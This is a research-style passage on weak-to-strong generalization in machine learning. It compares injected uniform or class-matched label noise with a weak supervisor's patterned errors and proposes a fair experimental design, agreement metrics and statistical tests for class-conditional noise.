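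Researchers have tested this explanation only with injected noise, and the results are mixed. When Rolnick and colleagues used easily confused digits as the wrong labels, their networks did slightly better than with digits in a random order. But in the 2025 experiment on relations in sentences, flips to similar classes did far more harm than uniform noise, probably because they were concentrated on a single wrong class. Confusing an example with a similar class may therefore do less harm than a random error when it happens once, but more when it keeps recurring.

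### True labels alongside weak ones

Predictable errors can also be an advantage if the student has some true labels. In *Strength from Weakness*, the student learned to classify CIFAR-10 images in two steps. One network trained on many weak labels. A second network then used the first one's features, and some of its own, to learn from fewer true labels. The weak labels came either from an image classifier with 90% accuracy or from random noise at nearly the same error rate.

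The experiment measured how quickly the student's error fell as the number of true labels, n, increased. If the error is proportional to

1/n^γ

then a larger exponent γ means faster learning. The number of weak labels increased with the square of n, starting from 8,000 weak labels for 2,000 true ones. The last column gives the error that remains after n doubles and the number of weak labels quadruples.

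| Weak labels | γ without weak labels | γ with weak labels | Error remaining when n doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the classifier | 0.46 | 0.97 | 51% |
| With random errors | 0.45 | 0.81 | 57% |

The classifier's labels raised γ more than the random ones did, even though slightly more of them were wrong. One reason may be that the second network can correct a consistent error. Suppose the first network learns to label pickup trucks as cars. The true labels can then teach the second network to output "truck" for images with the features of a pickup. Even wrong weak labels are useful for this purpose if they depend on the image in a regular way.

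The theory behind the experiment leads to the same conclusion. It assumes that some set of features predicts the weak labels perfectly, and its bound on the student's error includes a term for the first network's error in predicting these labels. With enough data, this term can approach zero when the labels come from a classifier, but it cannot fall below the noise rate when labels are flipped at random, because the flips cannot be predicted from the image.

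The exponents measure how fast the error falls, not how large it is, so the student with random labels could still be more accurate at some values of n. The experiment also doesn't include a student trained on weak labels alone, so it does not test whether the true labels are why the classifier's errors did less harm. In the usual weak-to-strong experiment, the student has no true labels to help it correct its supervisor's errors.

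Predictable errors can do more harm than random ones even when some true labels are available. In the 2026 study of medical images, the classifier also had some expert labels, yet on lymph-node images it did better with random flips than with BiomedCLIP's errors. BiomedCLIP was wrong far more often than the supervisor in *Strength from Weakness*, and the classifier trained on the expert and noisy labels together instead of in two steps. Either difference could explain why the two studies got opposite results.

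## How to compare injected noise with weak-model errors fairly

A weak supervisor may make more mistakes on one class than the other, fail mostly on hard inputs, and give the same wrong answer whenever an input contains a certain phrase. Uniform noise has none of these properties. If students trained on the two kinds of labels differ in accuracy, any of these properties could be the reason.

The design proposed below compares injected noise with weak-model errors through a series of label sets running from uniform noise to the real weak labels. Each set keeps one more property of the real errors than the set before it. Published studies have used parts of this series, but no weak-to-strong experiment appears to have used all of it.

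### Five label sets with the same number of errors

Suppose a weak supervisor labels 10,000 training inputs, half positive and half negative, and gets 70% of them right. It mislabels 20% of the positives and 40% of the negatives. In each class, half the inputs are hard and the rest are easy. The supervisor mislabels 5% of easy positives, 35% of hard positives, 15% of easy negatives and 65% of hard negatives.

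| Label set | Wrong labels on positives (easy + hard) | Wrong labels on negatives (easy + hard) | Student's accuracy with unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform flips | 750 + 750 | 750 + 750 | 100% |
| Class-matched flips | 500 + 500 | 1,000 + 1,000 | 100% |
| Difficulty-matched flips | 125 + 875 | 375 + 1,625 | 75% |
| A second weak model | about 1,000 in all | about 2,000 in all | about 70% |
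| The real weak labels | 125 + 875 | 375 + 1,625 | 70% |

The last column assumes a student that can learn any rule and gives each input its most probable label. With difficulty-matched flips, this student mislabels all the hard negatives, a quarter of the data, because most of their training labels are wrong. It also copies every error in a weak model's labels. Real students will do better or worse, but the column shows how much each property could matter by itself.

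Moving from uniform to class-matched flips isolates the effect of unequal error rates. In both sets, positive inputs get a positive label 40 percentage points more often than negative inputs, so the classes are about equally easy to tell apart. But 60% of the class-matched labels are positive, compared with 50% of the uniform ones. A student that fits the class-matched labels will call an input positive if its true chance of being positive is above 25%. This can lower accuracy on uncertain inputs, but it doesn't change how the student ranks them. Reporting a ranking measure such as AUC alongside accuracy shows whether the student ranks inputs less well or has only shifted its cut-off.

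Matching flip rates by class matters more when some classes are rare, as in Xu and colleagues' chest X-ray test, which found random flips more harmful than BiomedCLIP's errors. BiomedCLIP classified X-rays only as normal or abnormal, with an error rate of 28.3%, and Xu and colleagues flipped the labels for each of 15 findings at that rate. If 2% of X-rays show a finding, these flips leave about 143 correct positive labels in every 10,000 and add about 2,770 false ones. The result may therefore depend on applying one flip rate to rare findings, so it doesn't show that random errors are worse in general. Repeating the test with class-matched flips would show whether the result depends on that choice.

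Moving from class-matched to difficulty-matched flips concentrates the flips on hard inputs but keeps them random. Gu and colleagues suggest that on two-class tasks, errors on ambiguous inputs do more harm because they corrupt the labels that show the boundary between the classes. A drop in accuracy at this step would support that explanation, and a fixed pattern of errors could not be the cause because the flips are random.

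Replacing difficulty-matched flips with the mistakes of a second weak model makes the errors follow a fixed rule. The second model should be the same small model retrained on a different sample of true labels, with similar error rates in each class. A large model stopped early might reach the same accuracy but make different mistakes.

If the student gained a different amount from the second weak model than from the real one, accuracy and type of model together would not determine the gain. In Li and Cai's regression examples, accuracy alone did not determine it.

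The second model also lets us measure copying. Suppose each weak model is wrong on 3,000 of 10,000 test inputs, and they share 2,000 of these errors. A student trained on the first model's labels might repeat 500 of the 1,000 errors that only the first model makes and 150 of the 1,000 that only the second makes. A student trained on the second model's labels should show the reverse pattern. If it does, the difference of 35 percentage points would be strong evidence that students learn errors from the labels.

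Gu and colleagues provide the closest precedent. They built uniform and class-matched label flips at the same error rates as labels from trained models, and compared all three with human labels. But they trained students only on the uniform flips and the models' labels, which came from a pool of models instead of a single supervisor.

### Simulating errors that depend on the input

Matching label flips to the difficulty of the inputs requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the supervisor. If a researcher grouped inputs by the supervisor's own mistakes, the flipped labels would eventually reproduce the weak labels as the groups became finer.

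Burns and colleagues define an input's difficulty by the smallest model that consistently gets it right after training on true labels for other inputs. They used this measure to select training data, but it would also work for choosing which labels to flip. They also asked GPT-4 which of two questions was easier. Its rankings agreed fairly well with other measures of difficulty on mathematics, but less well on some language tasks, where it rated longer questions as harder even though the extra context may help small models.

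Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, describe a simple way to put errors on hard inputs. They train a network on true labels and average its predictions over all of training. They then flip labels, starting with the inputs for which the network gave a wrong class the highest average probability, until they reach the target error rate. At equal error rates, networks fitted these labels more easily than uniform noise but reached a much lower best test accuracy.

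This method is more extreme than difficulty-matched flips. In the example, it could mislabel the hardest 40% of negatives and none of the others, whereas the supervisor gets 35% of the hard negatives right. A student that can recognize hard inputs could learn a rule that reproduces these errors. *Learning with Feature-Dependent Label Noise* (2021) also uses a network trained on true labels, but it uses the network's confidence to set each label's probability of being flipped, which is closer to what the proposed sequence needs. It also adds random flips, which would help simulate a supervisor whose errors are only partly predictable.

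Some methods for generating input-dependent label noise stop depending on the input when there are only two classes. In *Part-dependent Label Noise*, Xia, Liu and colleagues (2020) draw a flip probability for each input at random, then use the input's features to choose the wrong label. They tested this on data with 10 or 20 classes. With two classes there is only one wrong label to choose, so the features have no effect and the noise is uniform. A researcher who used this method on yes-or-no questions to contrast with uniform noise would therefore have uniform noise in both conditions.

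*Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) provides another noise generator and finds that feature-dependent noise is the hardest kind to learn from. Gu and colleagues found exceptions to this ranking in tasks with many classes, which is a reason to run the whole sequence on each task.

### Settings that can decide the result

All five sets should use the same inputs, none of which the supervisor saw in training. The researcher should flip exact numbers of labels, so that chance does not change the error rate.

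**Hard or soft labels.** The simplest choice is to round every label to 0 or 1. If the experiment needs probabilities, flipped labels should have the same range of confidence as the weak supervisor's wrong labels. One way to do this is to collect the probabilities the supervisor gave when it was right and when it was wrong, separately for each class, then assign them at random to the intact and flipped labels respectively. This preserves the supervisor's overall confidence but removes the link between confidence and particular inputs.

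Sampling labels from the supervisor's probabilities, instead of using its chosen answers, can make the labels less accurate. Suppose that on a binary task the supervisor always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. A sampled label is then right with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%.

Under uniform flips at 30%, 10,000 labels are about as informative as 1,600 correct ones, and 500 are about as informative as 80. Random noise can therefore look harmful in a small experiment simply because there are too few labels to average out the errors. A student trained on 1,600 true labels is a useful extra baseline for the 10,000-label case. If it does about as well as the student trained on uniform flips, the reduced effective number of labels explains most of that student's shortfall from the ceiling.

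Training length often changes along with the number of labels. In the simulation in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, the student made 2,000 passes through 75 labels but 10,000 passes through 20,000 labels. With 256 examples per step, that is about 2,000 and nearly 800,000 training steps, respectively. The longer run was necessary for training to settle, but differences between the two students could come from the labels or the number of steps. Saving each student at regular intervals lets researchers compare the two after equal numbers of steps as well as at the end of training.

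The stopping point can favour one kind of error. Xu and colleagues used accuracy on correctly labelled images to decide when to stop training. This probably helped students trained on randomly flipped labels more, since early stopping prevents memorization but does less against patterned errors. The gap of about 0.1 in AUC between the two groups on lymph-node images might have been smaller at the end of training.

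A fair comparison should report the student's results at three points: when training ends, when the student best matches held-out labels from the same source as its training labels, and when it is most accurate on true labels. The third result shows how much of the difference between label sets comes from the choice of stopping point.

Li and Cai note that their linear analysis no longer holds if a researcher tunes settings such as the learning rate separately for each set of labels. But settings chosen for the weak labels may work poorly for randomly flipped ones. The safest approach is to run the comparison twice, once with the same settings for every set and once with the same amount of tuning for each.

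The student trained on true labels should have the same inputs and training as the other students. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, and its errors show which of the supervisor's errors a student would make even with correct labels. Repeat runs should use several random draws of the label flips and several weak supervisors, because training ten students on one supervisor's labels gives a lot of evidence about that supervisor but little about weak models in general.

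### What agreement can measure

Suppose a student is right on a share a of test inputs, and the test labels have uniform noise at rate e. With two classes, the flips are independent of the student's answers, so the two agree only as often as chance predicts:

expected agreement = a·(1 − e) + (1 − a)·e

A student with accuracy a = 0.9 agrees with binary labels flipped at random at rate e = 0.3 on 0.63 + 0.03, or 66%, of inputs. If the labels come from a weak model that is also right on 70% of inputs, agreement can reach 100%, because the student can learn to predict the wrong labels too. The two agreement rates are therefore not directly comparable, and 66% agreement with randomly flipped labels does not show that a student resists label errors better than one that agrees with a weak model on 82% of inputs.

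Under uniform noise, rearranging the formula gives the student's accuracy:

student accuracy = (agreement − e) / (1 − 2e)

The formula recovers the accuracy of 90% from an agreement of 66%. But if the student agrees with a real supervisor on 82% of inputs, it gives an impossible accuracy of 130%, because the student and the supervisor make some of the same mistakes.

Agreement should be measured on new inputs labelled by the same procedure, because a student can match every random flip in its training data by memorizing it. It is also better to measure it separately on the inputs with wrong labels. Under uniform noise, a student with 90% accuracy repeats about 10% of those wrong labels because it is wrong that often.

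The student and supervisor may share errors even if the student isn't copying. The evidence of copying is therefore how much more often the student makes the supervisor's errors when trained on the supervisor's labels than when trained on true labels.

PGR makes chance differences look large when the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling is small. If the supervisor's accuracy is 70% and the ceiling is 95%, one percentage point of student accuracy changes PGR by 0.04. If the ceiling is 75%, the same point changes it by 0.2. Papers should therefore report accuracies alongside PGR.

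### Testing for class-conditional noise

Chen and colleagues turned the limit on agreement into a statistical test. Under class-conditional noise, the true class is the only thing about an input that helps to predict its noisy label. No model can therefore do better than to give each class its most common noisy label, and

highest possible agreement = sum over classes of (share of the class × rate of its most common label)

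In the example, this limit is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 70%. Under class-conditional noise, the probability that agreement on m new inputs exceeds the limit by at least d is at most exp(−2md²). If a student matches 80% of 1,000 new weak labels, that probability is at most about two in a billion, so class-conditional noise cannot plausibly describe the errors. With 100 labels, it could be as high as 14%.

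Chen and colleagues applied the test to Clothing1M, a dataset of a million clothing images with noisy labels. They trained a network on half the images and compared its predictions with the labels of the other half. Class-conditional noise would have caused at least 38.2% disagreement, but they observed 16.1%. They put the probability of so little disagreement under class-conditional noise at less than 1 in 10^21,250. The calculation treats the estimated confusion rates as exact, so that number means little, but the estimates would have to be very wrong to explain a gap of 22 percentage points.

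The input determines a weak supervisor's errors, so the test is useful for showing whether a particular student can predict them. Staying below the limit does not establish that the noise is class-conditional, because the student may only be bad at predicting the errors. A student trained on true labels can also exceed the limit by making some of the same errors as the supervisor, so a result above the limit is not proof of copying.

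Wei and colleagues used a test that doesn't require a student to learn the errors. They divided the images of each true class in CIFAR-10 into five clusters of similar images, then checked whether human annotators made the same mistakes at the same rates in every cluster. The rates differed between clusters far more than they would by chance under class-conditional flips (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶). They repeated the measurement ten times on the same labels, so the p-value probably overstates the strength of the evidence.

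The same check would work on a weak supervisor. In the example, class-matched flips would usually put between about 180 and 220 errors in any cluster of 500 negative inputs. If a cluster had 350 errors, the supervisor would be failing consistently there, and the researcher could look at those inputs.

*Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues, 2021) describes a test that only distinguishes class-conditional noise from uniform noise. The test needs inputs that even an expert would find equally likely to belong to either class. Uniform noise leaves their probability of a positive label at 50%, while the class-matched flips in the example would raise it to 60%. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Noise Using Local Maximum Likelihood* (Yang, Poyiadzi and colleagues, 2023) extends the test to more flexible models. Neither version tests whether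 errors depend on the input within a class. A researcher who has the true labels can count the errors in each class, so these tests are mainly useful for human labels that nobody has checked.

### Predictions that separate the explanations

A comparison at one training size can fit almost any explanation of why students improve. The explanations differ more in how results should change as training size increases. The table applies these explanations to real weak labels.

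| Explanation of the gain | More labels | Longer training | Larger student | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels cancel out among similar inputs | Accuracy approaches the ceiling | Memorization may lower accuracy, but copying on new inputs does not increase | Accuracy rises with the ceiling | Copying on new inputs increases with more labels |
| The student's features cannot represent the errors | The gain levels off above zero | The gain remains | The gain shrinks if the new features can represent the errors | The same student eventually copies the errors |
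| The student learns the task before the errors | The gain shrinks if training steps also increase | The gain rises, then falls | No clear prediction | The gain survives very long training on many labels |
| The student already knows the task | A few labels are enough | The gain may fall as training overwrites that knowledge | The gain grows | A student without pretraining gains as much |

More than one explanation may be right, so a result against one shows only that it isn't the whole cause. Uniform flips can be used to check the experiment itself, because their errors cancel out. If accuracy under uniform flips doesn't approach the ceiling as labels increase, the experiment probably has too few labels or a training problem, and its results on weak labels will be hard to interpret.

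Xu and colleagues trained a classifier on lymph-node images with 5,000 expert labels and reached an AUC of 0.970. Adding 1,000 labels from BiomedCLIP lowered the AUC to 0.954, adding 5,000 lowered it to 0.937, and adding 50,000 lowered it to 0.874. If BiomedCLIP's errors cancelled out, adding more of its labels should not keep making the classifier worse. But each addition also reduced the weight of the expert labels in training. Adding the same numbers of labels with randomly flipped errors instead would show how much of the decline comes from that reduced weight.

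The evidence on student size is mixed. When BiomedCLIP's labels dominated training, six classifiers with 8 to 89 million parameters all reached an AUC between 0.841 and 0.865, close to BiomedCLIP's 0.84. Xu and colleagues' theory predicts this for any student that can represent the labelling model's errors. But in Burns and colleagues' experiments, larger students agreed less with their supervisor's errors.

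Prior knowledge could explain why these results differ. Most of the image classifiers were pretrained on everyday photographs, which probably gave them little knowledge of cancer at any size, while a larger language model can answer more of the questions correctly before it is trained on weak labels. The language models also covered a much wider range of sizes, a factor of about ten million in training compute compared with a factor of 11 in size for the classifiers. Testing image students of several sizes with and without pretraining on medical images would help separate the effect of prior knowledge from that of size.

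The full design requires 225 training runs, covering every combination of five label sets, three numbers of labels and three student sizes, with five repeats of each. Saved copies of each student cover the different training lengths without further runs. Burns and colleagues found that training only a linear classifier on fixed features gave similar trends to fine-tuning and was much faster. A researcher could run the whole grid that way and fine-tune students only for the most important comparisons. Testing the explanation based on missing features would still require fine-tuned students, because a linear classifier can represent fewer of the supervisor's errors to begin with.
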